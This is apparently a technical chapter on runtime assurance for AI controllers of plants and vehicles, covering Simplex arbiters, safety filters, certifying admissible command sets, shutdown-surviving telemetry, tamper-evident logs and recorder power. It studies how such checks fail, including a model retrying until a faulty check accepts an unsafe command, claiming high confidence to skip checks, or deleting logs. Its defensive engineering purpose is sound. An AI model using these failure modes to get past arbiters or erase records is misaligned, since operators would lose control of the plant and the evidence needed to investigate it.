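Suppose a model drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. The fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the car's brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car travels 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres before they act and another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while slowing down, so it needs 12 metres to stop.

An arbiter that switches at exactly 12 metres would be too late. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car may be 12.1 metres away at one check and well inside the limit at the next. The model may also speed up in between. With speed $v$, time $T$ between checks, acceleration $a$, latency $\tau$ and braking $b$, the distance the car needs at the current check is

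$$D = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + v'\tau + \frac{v'^2}{2b}, \qquad v' = v + aT$$

If the model can accelerate the car at 3 m/s², the car can travel 1.015 metres and reach 10.3 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 2.06 + 10.61 = 12.67 metres. The arbiter therefore has to switch now if the obstacle is closer than about 13.7 metres.

Slower checks make the arbiter much more cautious:

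| Time between checks | Distance at which the arbiter must switch |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 12.2 m |
| 0.1 s | 13.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 20.9 m |

These figures are for a car that stops accelerating as soon as the arbiter decides to switch. If the model's last command stays in effect during the 0.2 seconds of latency, the car reaches 10.9 m/s before it starts to brake, and the threshold for checks every 0.1 seconds rises to 15.0 metres.

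The thresholds also assume a dry road. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 20.8 metres instead of 13.7. An arbiter that still used the dry-road figure would let the car come about seven metres too close, and the proof would not cover this case because it assumes stronger braking.

### Computing the recoverable set

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways to apply the switching rule. The arbiter can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the plant could move in one step, and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. The car's threshold works like this, because it assumes the worst acceleration whatever the model's command. The arbiter can also simulate the model's actual command for one step, which avoids switching when the model is already braking. If the plant's response is uncertain, the arbiter has to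 compute every state the plant might reach and switch if any lies outside the recoverable set.

Few plants have a recoverable set as simple as a car's stopping distance. For more complicated ones, engineers can use a barrier certificate, a function $h$ of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero elsewhere. Under the fallback controller it must also satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \sigma(h) \ge 0$$

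where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. When $h$ reaches zero, this inequality prevents it from falling any further, so a plant that starts with positive $h$ stays safe under the fallback.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) turns a barrier certificate $h$ into a switching rule. Its arbiter uses the current value of $h$ and its rates of change under the model's command to extrapolate one time step ahead, giving $\hat h$. The arbiter switches if $\hat h - \lambda \le 0$, where $\lambda$ is the largest possible extrapolation error. It also switches if any variable is so close to the edge of its operating range that one step could take it out, because the error limit holds only inside that range.

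Damare and colleagues tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which a neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels. The fallback was a droop controller, a simple proportional controller common in power systems. The voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 0.48 kV, so the upper limit was 0.4944 kV. To see how early the arbiter would switch, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the arbiter switched at an average of 0.4921 kV, about three steps (9 milliseconds, at 3.2 milliseconds a step) before the voltage would have crossed the limit.

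The arbiter therefore let the model operate in almost all of the safe range. In the same configuration, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback, and never triggered a switch in 100 runs. But the margin was only 0.46 percent of the voltage limit. That was enough here because the simulator's voltages differed by at most 0.08 percent from those given by the equations behind the certificate. On real equipment the mismatch can be far larger.

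The recoverable set also covers only the hazards that engineers thought to include. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty commands that were safe for driving but ruined the trip, for example by making them skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use too much fuel. A Simplex arbiter that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the cars completed 44 percent of their missions, the same as with no arbiter. When the arbiter also predicted progress towards the goal, the figure rose to 73 percent. This arbiter was built to find these kinds of faults, so the gain would probably be smaller for faults nobody anticipated.

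A cooling plant can fail in the same way. If it makes ice at night for the next day's cooling, a model could keep every temperature within limits all morning but use up the ice before the afternoon heat. An arbiter that checks only temperatures would not switch to the fallback until the room started to warm, when there would be no ice left for the fallback to use. The definition of a recoverable state should therefore include how much ice is left.

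### Checking the fallback's plan while the plant runs

Simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. That is realistic for a controller that only brakes, but much harder for one that has to steer a robotaxi to the kerb with the help of a trained model. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by having the arbiter check the fallback's plans during operation. In each control cycle:

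1. The model proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the plant to a state where it can remain, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The arbiter simulates the whole sequence. If the plant's behaviour is uncertain, it computes every state the plant might reach.
4. If the sequence is safe throughout and can end in that state indefinitely, the arbiter stores it and carries out its first command, which is the model's.
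5. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the arbiter discards it and carries out the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

The arbiter always holds a plan it has already found safe, and replaces it only with another safe plan. The plant is therefore safe even if the model and the fallback are both faulty, provided the plant starts with a safe plan and the arbiter's model of the plant is accurate. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the arbiter never overrides the model if all the model's commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the arbiter recognises that plan as safe.

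Tests of the method used simulated F-16 aircraft that started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and its advice could be wrong when more were involved. The arbiter had to keep every pair at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
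|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their direct routes, a different benefit from the other two cases, because it intervened only when the next plan would have broken the limit. In another test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle. The arbiter rejected ten proposals, and all the robots reached their targets while staying at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum of 1.7.

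Checking whole plans takes a lot of computation. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. If one processor core simulates 15 aircraft in turn, it can simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. When time runs out, the arbiter stays safe but follows its stored plan, so the model would seldom be in control. The robots' motion was simpler, and a check for seven of them that allowed for uncertain measurements or disturbances took about two milliseconds.

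A stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it does not react to new measurements. When Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty about the robots' speeds, the range of positions each robot might reach widened with every step of the plan. Conventional feedback control would have kept that range narrower.

If a plant's owner switches off every trained model at once and the fallback is itself a trained model, nothing produces new plans, and the plant can only follow the last one stored. That is acceptable for a car if the plan ends with the car stopped at the kerb. The aircraft's initial plan was to fly in circles forever, which only gives a pilot or another controller time to take over.

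### Returning control to the model

In the original Simplex designs, once the system took control away from a model, the model stayed disabled until a person enabled it again. This is sensible when nobody knows why the model misbehaved, but inconvenient when a generally good model has only come too close to a limit, especially if the fallback cannot do the whole job. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex adds conditions for returning control to the model automatically.

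Returning control as soon as the switching rule no longer applies can make control alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Suppose the car from the braking example is 13.6 metres from the obstacle when the arbiter switches, and the brakes happen to respond at once. By the next check, the car has slowed to 9.5 m/s and is 12.6 metres away. At that speed it needs only 12.5 metres, so the arbiter returns control to the model, which accelerates again. At the following check the car is too close and the arbiter switches again, so control could switch ten times a second.

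To prevent repeated switching back and forth, the condition for returning control can be made stricter than the condition for switching. Engineers call this hysteresis. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover that could stop within 0.2 metres from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. It had to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and they allowed another centimetre for gaps between its distance sensors. At top speed, the arbiter therefore switched if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. It returned control only at 0.81 metres, adding the distance the rover could travel in five steps.

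The arbiter can use a prediction instead of a distance to decide when to return control to the model. It simulates the plant under the model's control for a number of steps and returns control only if no switch would occur in that time. Damare and colleagues use an estimate that takes less computation. Their arbiter returns control when the barrier function $h$ is so large that, at its current rate of change, it would take at least a chosen number of steps to reach zero. If the estimate is wrong, the plant remains safe because the switching rule applies again as soon as the model regains control, so the only consequence is another change of controller.

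Neural Simplex also retrains the model while the fallback is in control. The model keeps computing commands that nobody carries out, a simulator works out what each would have done, and the training algorithm penalises the unrecoverable ones. In 10,000 rover runs, the arbiter switched in 456, and the fallback was in control for about 71,000 steps in total. Phan and colleagues then tested the model on its own from 1,000 starting points:

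| | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have triggered a switch | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so part of the improvement may be knowledge of that particular field.

In a second case, a model controlled insulin delivery for a simulated patient, and the fallback turned the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the model. It reached an unrecoverable state, in which glucose would fall below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off, in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The arbiter did not guard against high glucose in the same way, and a real patient whose pump stays off for hours risks ketoacidosis. A fallback that is safe only for a while needs either a way to return control or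 a second fallback.

Retraining is a problem for anyone who switched the model off on purpose, because the model that regains control is not the one they switched off. The arbiter's guarantee holds for any model, so retraining makes no difference for the hazards in the recoverable set. But the guarantee does not cover efficiency, wear or hazards that engineers left out. An owner should therefore allow automatic return only after an ordinary intervention by the arbiter. If a person ordered the shutdown, a person should decide when the model returns and which version to use.

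### Correcting commands instead of switching

A safety filter leaves the model in control but changes any command that would be unsafe. The usual kind looks for the command closest to the model's own that still satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) + \sigma(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 13 metres from the obstacle, and the model requests an acceleration of 3 m/s². A Simplex arbiter brakes at the full 5 m/s². A filter chooses the largest acceleration that, if applied for the next 0.1 seconds, would still leave the car able to stop in time. Here that is zero, so the car holds its speed. At 12.5 metres the filter would brake at about 2.2 m/s². Passengers notice this much less than full braking, and the model can continue its task.

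The filter must solve this optimisation problem in every control cycle. This is quick for some plants, but for others the calculation may not finish in time, or no command may satisfy all the limits. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that filters can chatter. Near the edge of the safe set, small changes in a measurement make the filter rapidly start and stop correcting, which wears out the actuators.

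Hysteresis helps a filter in the same way it helps a switch. Limiting how fast the command can change also helps, but it slows the emergency response, so the designer has to include the limit when computing the safe set.

The system can also smooth the change by blending the two commands, giving the model's less weight and the fallback's more as the plant approaches a limit. However, the weighted average can be worse than either command. If the model steers 10 degrees left around a pole and the fallback steers 10 degrees right, equal weights send the car straight into the pole. A blended controller is therefore harder to prove safe than the fallback alone.

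A filter also needs a command to correct, so if the model crashes or an operator switches it off, the plant still needs a complete fallback controller. A plant can use a filter for small corrections during normal operation and a switch to the fallback controller for everything else.

Designers have to be careful when they train a model with a filter, because the model may come to depend on it completely. Phan and colleagues trained models to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, a safe controller replaced each unrecoverable action, and the training algorithm learned only from the replacement. When they tested these models without the protection, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action. Models that received a penalty for such actions produced none. The owner should therefore not treat a test without unsafe actions as evidence that the model is safe if the filter was on.

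### When the model can try again

The Simplex rule assumes that the plant's state is known and that the arbiter checks one command per cycle. Many models produce several candidate commands and use whichever passes the check. Luo and colleagues' cooling model chose from up to 100,000 candidate actions per cycle. Some of its constraints applied to later measurements, so checking them required predictions.

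Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026 with proofs but no experiments, show how repeated attempts can undermine such a check. Suppose that every command the model can propose is unsafe in the current state, and that the arbiter's test wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5 percent of the time. If the model submits one command after another until the test accepts one, and the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe command gets through after $k$ attempts is

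$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

This is 0.40 for 10 attempts and 0.92 for 50. The result depends on how the errors are related:

| Attempts | Test errs on all commands together | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A model can get past the protection without being malicious if it tries again after a rejection, as language-model planners commonly do. Independence makes two safety trips more reliable than one, but it makes the protection worse here because a single error is enough to let the model through.

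Wan and colleagues' solution is to certify the whole set of admissible commands. Before considering any proposal, the arbiter computes from the measurements which commands it would accept. The set includes only commands that keep the plant within its limits and leave the fallback able to take over. The relevant error is then the chance that the set contains even one unsafe command. Repeated proposals from the model do not increase this chance, because they do not change the set.

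The right quantity to control is provably the chance that the set of candidate commands contains an unsafe one. In the worst case, a model has access to the true state of the plant and selects an unsafe command whenever the set contains one. The chance that an unsafe command is carried out then equals the chance that the set contains one, and no other model can make it higher. A test that limits only the error for each candidate cannot guarantee a limit on this chance.

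When measurements are uncertain, the arbiter should accept only commands that are safe in every state consistent with the measurements. Suppose a server room's true temperature could be anywhere from 24 to 26 °C. At 24 °C, the cooling valve may be between 30 and 80 percent open, because less would let the room warm too fast and more could freeze the coil. At 26 °C, the range is 45 to 95 percent. If both limits rise steadily between those temperatures, the arbiter accepts only positions from 45 to 80 percent. A better thermometer would widen that range. If the thermometer were much worse, there might be no valve position that is safe at every possible temperature, and the arbiter would then transfer control to the fallback.

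Over a whole run, the chance that the plant breaks its limits is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the arbiter admits a command at step $t$ that is not safe for every state in that range, and $\eta$ is the chance that the design-time safety proof does not hold.

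An arbiter that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so if $\varepsilon_t$ is one in a million, the middle term reaches 3.6 percent in an hour. If $\Gamma$ and $\eta$ are 0.1 percent each, the limit is 3.8 percent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation with no random sampling, which an engineer can verify once. The middle term is then zero, and the limit falls to 0.2 percent. In the classic Simplex design, which has exact measurements and one proposal per cycle, only $\eta$ remains.

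The bound holds for any model, even if someone replaces it during the run. An owner could therefore retrain the AI component without repeating the safety proof, as Neural Simplex does. But the assumptions are demanding:

- The model has no other route to the actuator. This is the no-bypass condition from the previous section.
- The arbiter does not relax its checks on the model's word. If it skips a check whenever the model reports high confidence, a model that always reports high confidence has a bypass.
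- The estimated range has to hold whatever the model does. A range calibrated on data from one model's normal operation may be wrong for its successor.
- The range has to cover all the measurements together. With 13 independent measurements and a 95 percent range for each, the chance that all 13 true values lie within their ranges is only 51 percent.
- One arbiter controls access to the plant. The proof does not cover a plant where several arbiters each guard their own valve.

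### When two states look alike

Better calculation cannot make up for missing measurements. Suppose a plant has no flow sensor, and a 30 percent valve opening is safe when both cooling pumps are running but unsafe when one has stopped. If the available readings are the same in both cases, any rule that accepts the 30 percent opening when it is safe will also accept it when it is unsafe.

Wan and colleagues express this as a limit on every possible arbiter:

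$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the chance that the arbiter certifies a faulty set in the dangerous state, and $\beta$ is the chance that it rejects the command in the state where the command is safe. The quantity $\delta$ measures how well the readings distinguish the two states. It is 0 if the readings are identical in both states and 1 if they never overlap.

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the owner accepts a risk $\alpha$ of 1 percent, then $\beta$ is at least 0.89, so the arbiter has to reject the 30 percent opening at least 89 percent of the time when both pumps are working. Improving the arbiter's software cannot lower this minimum, but adding a flow sensor that distinguishes the two states can.

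Without the sensor, the owner still has safe options. An interlock could prevent the dangerous state by stopping the plant from running on one pump. The arbiter could allow only valve positions that are safe both with one pump and with two. If there are none, it has to use the fallback, which must also be safe in both cases. The limit concerns readings that have not been falsified, and an attacker who can falsify them can make a dangerous state look safe.

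### Choosing among several fallbacks

With only one fallback controller, the arbiter may have to take control from the model earlier than necessary. For example, a fallback that recovers well on a straight path may do badly in a sharp curve, where another could allow a later switch. In their October 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues let the arbiter choose among several fallbacks.

Their test vehicle was a small wheeled robot, the kind that might deliver parcels, which had to stay within one metre of its path. They examined 24 settings of a conventional path-following controller and selected two. The slow one, with a target speed of 1.0 m/s, could recover from more situations, while the fast one, at 1.5 m/s, usually recovered sooner. For each setting, they computed in advance the states from which the controller could recover at different path curvatures, which took about 100 minutes per setting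 on a laptop. As the robot drove, the arbiter estimated the curvature ahead and looked up the set of recoverable states for that curvature.

The model could keep control as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted next state. If none could, the arbiter switched to the last fallback that had met this condition. During the recovery, the arbiter could change to another fallback only if its worst-case recovery time was shorter, so it could not alternate between fallbacks endlessly. The model regained control once the robot was well inside a region around the path where the active fallback was provably stable.

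Jäger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations using the same equations as the proof, and made the steering turn the wrong way for three seconds in each. Looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within the one-metre limit every time. With both fallbacks available, the arbiter let the robot drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before switching, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slow fallback and 0.39 metres with only the fast one.

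The real robot was less predictable because its wheels slipped and its motors took time to respond. The table shows the largest distance from the path in tests on circles of three curvatures, again with injected faults. One step is 0.05 seconds.

| Steps the arbiter looked ahead | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 5 | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
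| 10 | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

When the arbiter looked only one step ahead, it followed a rule that was correct for the equations, but the robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path. Looking further ahead compensates for some of the mismatch between the equations and the robot, but Jäger and colleagues found by experiment how far ahead the arbiter had to look, so the proof no longer covers that setting. An owner therefore has to tune and test the arbiter on the real plant, even if the proof is sound.

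At ten steps, neither fallback alone exceeded the limit in 86 interventions, while the pair exceeded it three times in 43. These failures happened when the fast fallback took over during a recovery, and the additional change of controller caused them. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to test every permitted transition between fallbacks as well as every fallback.

Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track, with both fallbacks available and a look-ahead of 12 steps. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Excluding activations at the start and end of the track, the arbiter intervened about once per run, for roughly a second each time. It was also fast enough for a small computer. Across about 82,000 decisions in the circle tests, each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, of the 50 available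 per cycle.

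## Telemetry and logs that outlast the model

Poor measurements limit how well an arbiter can work, as well as the fallback controller and the operator who take over from a model. The design goal requires measurements and records to continue after the shutdown, but a plant uses telemetry for three purposes with different needs. The times below are typical for a cooling plant.

| Use | How soon the data must arrive | How complete it must be | What makes it trustworthy |
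|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the plant | Within one control cycle, e.g. 1 s | A missing value is tolerable if the controller notices | The value comes from the instrument, and a flag marks it if it is old or faulty |
| Informing operators | A few seconds | Every alarm, and the current state of every controller | The display marks old values and predictions that have stopped |
| Reconstructing events | Minutes or hours | No gaps, especially around the switch | Nobody can change it afterwards |

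When the model is switched off, the fallback controller needs a fresh reading in its next cycle. The operators need more information than before, because they have to see which controller is in charge and which setpoints it uses. The recorder's data can arrive late, but it needs to show the minutes before the switch in finer detail than usual.

A buffer can provide that detail with little memory. Suppose the recorder normally stores 500 signals once a second but holds the last ten minutes in memory at ten readings a second. At 16 bytes per reading, the buffer takes 48 megabytes. When the arbiter switches, the recorder saves the buffer permanently. Many historians save space by storing a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount. A steady thermometer and a failed one then look the same in the archive, so the historian should also store a regular signal that each instrument is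 still working.

### The data path

Telemetry survives the model's shutdown if the readings reach everything else without passing through the model's computer. In the cooling plant, the data can flow like this:

1. The thermometer's wire ends at the PLC that runs the loop. The PLC adds the time and a flag for the reading's quality.
2. The PLC uses the reading itself and sends copies to the arbiter, the operator display and the recorder. The safety trips have their own sensors, and the recorder receives only their status.
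3. A server at the edge of the plant network sends a further copy out to the model.
4. The model sends its proposed setpoints back over a different link to a command gateway. The gateway checks that each message comes from the model's account, names one of the 12 permitted setpoints, has not expired and lies within the allowed range.
5. The gateway puts valid proposals in the arbiter's mailbox. The arbiter picks a command, and the recorder stores both the proposal and the command that the arbiter picked.
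6. A position sensor on the valve measures what the valve actually did, and its reading takes the same route as the thermometer's.

If somebody switches the model off, no proposals arrive in steps 4 and 5, and everything else continues.

### One-way links, brokers and pushed data

The strictest way to send data to the model is through a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Typically, it is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant's end and only a light detector at the model's end. No software fault or stolen password can make it carry data back to the plant.

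Ordinary network programs require the receiver to confirm each message, which the one-way diode prevents. A program at the plant's end supplies the confirmations locally and sends numbered packets through the diode, and a program at the far end reassembles them. The receiver cannot request a lost packet again. At 500 packets a second, random losses of one in a thousand would remove about 43,000 packets a day. Sending everything twice would reduce this to about 43 if the losses are independent, and the packet numbers would show which were missing. The complete archive therefore belongs on the plant's side of the diode.

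A data diode suits a model that only advises, because a person can type its suggestions into the plant's own system. A model that writes setpoints needs a return link to the plant. The owner can make that link one-way too, but it would still carry a dangerous setpoint, so the checks at the command gateway have to block it.

A broker is a server between the two networks. The plant publishes readings to it and the model collects them, so the two never connect directly. In a push-based transfer, the plant opens every connection and sends data out, and the firewall rejects connections from outside. Pushing costs less than a diode but is less secure, because confirmations still travel back to the plant, and an attacker could get in through a flaw in the program that reads them.

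In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies prefer pushed or brokered transfer and advise owners to send out only the features or summaries the model needs. For data that has to cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", which are intermediate stores whose contents and use are checked. They also want owners to log network traffic and access at the AI's connections, and to track which data leaves the plant and under whose identity.

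If the model receives only a summary, such as a five-minute average, the recorder has to store both the summary and the raw readings. An investigator needs both because the program that calculated the summary may have been at fault.

### What the record must hold

Suppose the water in the cooling plant gets too warm and control passes from the model to the fallback. An investigator must be able to tell from the record whether the model, the arbiter, an instrument or a person was responsible.

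| Item | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Supply water 46.2 °F, reading valid | Whether the model had correct data |
| Model version | Identifier of the parameters and settings in use | Whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Proposed command | Setpoint of 48 °F | What the model tried to do |
| Executed command | Setpoint of 44 °F, valve at 62 percent | What the plant actually received |
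| Arbiter state | Authority period 17, fallback in control | Which controller was responsible at each moment |
| Reason for the switch | Predicted temperature outside the recoverable set | Whether a limit, a lost heartbeat or a person triggered it |
| Operator actions | Operator 4 acknowledged an alarm | What people knew and did |
| Time | 14:03:10.2, clock error below 10 ms | The order of events |

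Proposed and executed commands need separate log entries because they differ whenever the arbiter overrides the model. If the historian stores only the executed setpoint of 44 °F, a model that has proposed dangerous setpoints all week will look harmless until somebody weakens the arbiter.

Clock errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose the arbiter logs the switch at 14:03:10.2 and the pump controller logs the pump stopping at 14:03:09.5. The pump seems to have failed first, and the arbiter to have responded. But if the pump controller's clock is one second slow, the pump really stopped at 14:03:10.5, and the handover may have caused the failure. The machines should therefore synchronise their clocks, and each should record its estimated clock error so investigators know which sequences they can trust.

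CISA describes an audit trail of all operating data, including times, inputs and outputs, for a model that recommends maintenance from read-only data. The log for a model with authority over the plant also needs entries for the arbiter and the executed commands. The model also needs the distinct AI identity that the guidance asks for. If it worked through an operator's account, the log would show the 48 °F setpoint as that operator's.

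Storing this data takes little space for a setpoint optimiser. At eight bytes each, the 62 values that Luo and colleagues' cooling model read or wrote in every cycle would fill about 143 kilobytes a day. Storing all of the model's candidate actions would take up to 2.8 gigabytes a day. An owner can instead store the model version and random seed, and regenerate the candidates if an investigator needs them.

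A full record lets investigators repeat a decision but doesn't necessarily explain it. CISA warns that large language models and deep learning systems are often opaque, and leaves open whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology.

### Keeping the model out of the record

A model that can edit the log can destroy evidence of its own faults, even unintentionally. A language-model agent told to free disk space might delete old logs, and an attacker who controls the model can use any permission it has. The recorder should therefore collect commands from the gateway and the arbiter. It can also store any explanation the model sends for a decision, but that explanation may be wrong.

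The recorder's software should only allow new entries, and the model's account should have no access to the storage. A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if anybody alters the text. For each entry $r_i$, the recorder computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

where the bars mean that it joins the previous code to the new entry. If someone changes entry 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An intruder with full control of the recorder could recompute all the codes, or cut off the last hour and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. To prevent this, the recorder can send its latest code to a separate machine every minute. The chain protects only what the recorder received, so a false reading from a thermometer stays in the archive as a perfectly preserved false reading.

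### Saving the model's state

Ending a model's process erases whatever it held only in memory. A cooling optimiser may lose a few internal values from earlier cycles, but a language-model agent loses the text it was working from, its plan, its pending requests to other programs and its record of the tasks it has started. Investigators may need all of this to find out why the model acted as it did.

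Copying the model's memory takes time, so its authority to issue commands must be withdrawn first. If the memory holds 80 gigabytes and the storage can write 2 gigabytes a second, the copy takes 40 seconds. Once the arbiter is blocking the model's commands and the write path is closed, the administrator pauses the process, copies its memory and then ends it. The software that manages the server should make the copy, because a faulty or compromised model may not save its own state correctly.

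If the model learns in service, the copy should include its exact parameters, because retraining like Neural Simplex's can, within minutes, replace the version that caused the switch. A crash or power cut leaves nothing to copy, so the model's server has to save its state regularly during normal operation. The memory may also contain passwords and access tokens, so the administrator should revoke them and restrict access to the copy. CISA adds that a model can retain process data it was trained on, which makes old model versions sensitive too.

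### Recording rules for automated vehicles

Road vehicles show how much a record's usefulness depends on what triggers it. Three existing rules differ widely:

| Rule | What the vehicle records | When |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | Switching on and off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency and minimal-risk manoeuvres, serious failures | At every such event, with a time accurate to one second |
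| US rule on event data recorders (Part 563) | Speed, accelerator, brakes and similar signals | In a crash, traditionally for the five seconds before it |
| California's Vehicle Code, for autonomous vehicles | Sensor data from the automated driving system | In a collision, for at least 30 seconds before it |

The UN rule comes closest to requiring a record of a change of authority. The software version must be identifiable for each event, and if several events share a timestamp, the record must still show their order. The rule does not require the sensor readings that would explain why the system gave up control, whereas California's rule requires sensor data in a form that nobody can overwrite. The US rule applies only if a manufacturer chooses to fit a recorder, and it was written for cars with human drivers. In December 2024, the US road safety agency NHTSA adopted a change that lengthens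 the recording from five seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten.

In the Tempe crash, a five-second recording would have missed the first detection of the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. It would have included the car's speed but not the system's changing classifications. The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan would have triggered neither of the crash-based recordings, because they stood still in their lanes without a collision. Plant owners should therefore record every change of authority, whether or not damage follows.

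### The Jeju Air recorders

A recorder also needs power, and an emergency may cut it off. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 struck birds as its crew broke off a landing at Muan airport in South Korea. The crew turned back and landed on the opposite runway with the landing gear up. The aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment, and 179 of the 181 people on board died.

According to the South Korean Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025), the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder both stopped at 08:58:50. The aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57, so the recordings lack the last four minutes and seven seconds, including the whole return to the runway and the belly landing. Investigators still placed the distress call at 08:58:56. They did so with the help of the control tower's records, according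 to The Asia Business Daily's *'Jeju Hanggong Chamsa' Passenger Plane's Black Box Stopped*. A copy of important data kept outside the plant can fill gaps in the same way.

The cause of the stoppage is not established. Two weeks after the crash, Claims Journal (2025) reported that authorities suspected both engines had shut down, cutting almost all electrical power. The Asia Business Daily's *Black box storage becomes difficult when both engines fail* quotes the view that power failed completely, since the aircraft's automatic position broadcasts had also stopped. According to Aviacionline, the flight data recorder on this type of aircraft has no battery supply, so it stops as soon as all engine power sources fail.

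The Korean broadcaster SBS obtained the investigators' unpublished interim findings in January 2026. According to 전 and 이, in *[단독] "안되겠다" 직후 '퍼벅'…75초 조종실 대화엔 (풀영상)*, the flight data recorder drew its power from the left engine's generator and the voice recorder from the right engine's. Either generator could power both recorders if the other failed. But both recorders stopped just after the crew shut down the left engine, and the 181 pages of findings contained no explanation. The inquiry was still open in July 2026, when the Korean news site iNews24 reported that the board's new chair wanted to speed it up.

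The cause is still undetermined, but two linked generators did not keep either recorder running. A small battery for each recorder would not have depended on the engines. Since 2010, US rules have required about ten minutes of backup power for the voice recorder on new aircraft, more than twice the length of the gap in the recordings. Boeing delivered this aircraft in September 2009, and The Korea Times (2025) cites media reports that it had no such battery.

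The danger was well known by then. Claims Journal reports that the NTSB recommended independent power for voice recorders in the late 1990s, including on older aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration considered retrofitting too expensive, and the NTSB later accepted its approach. In 2002, both recorders on a Garuda Indonesia 737 failed when its engines lost power in a thunderstorm. More than half of the 101 Boeing 737-800s flying in South Korea at the time of the Jeju Air crash had no backup supply. Even the newer rule requires backup power only for the voice recorder, so following it would have preserved the crew's words but not the engine data.

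No AI was involved in the crash, but a plant recorder can lose power in a similar way if it sits in the model's server cabinet and staff cut the power to that cabinet. The recorder needs its own battery. The instruments, PLCs and network switches that send it data need batteries too, or it will have nothing to record during an emergency. These batteries should last for the longest emergency the owner expects to have to explain.

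### When every controller reads the same false value

Suppose the only thermometer in a server room sticks at 24 °C. The model treats the room as cool and reduces the cooling to save energy. The arbiter runs on its own computer, but it relies on the same reading, so it predicts a safe temperature and allows the command. If an operator suspects a problem and switches the model off, the fallback controller also receives 24 °C and leaves the cooling low. The historian has its own power supply and an intact hash chain, but it records a steady 24 °C while the servers overheat.

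The computers in this example are separate and working correctly, but they all rely on the same faulty measurement, and only another measurement can reveal the fault. A second thermometer of the same make in the same place could fail with the first, so measuring a different physical quantity is often a better check. If the servers draw 500 kW of electricity, nearly all of it becomes heat. If cooling water flows at 20 kg a second and leaves the room 3.6 °C warmer than it entered, it carries away about 20 × 4.19 × 3.6 ≈ 300 kW. The remaining 200 kW must be warming the room, even if the stuck thermometer shows no change.

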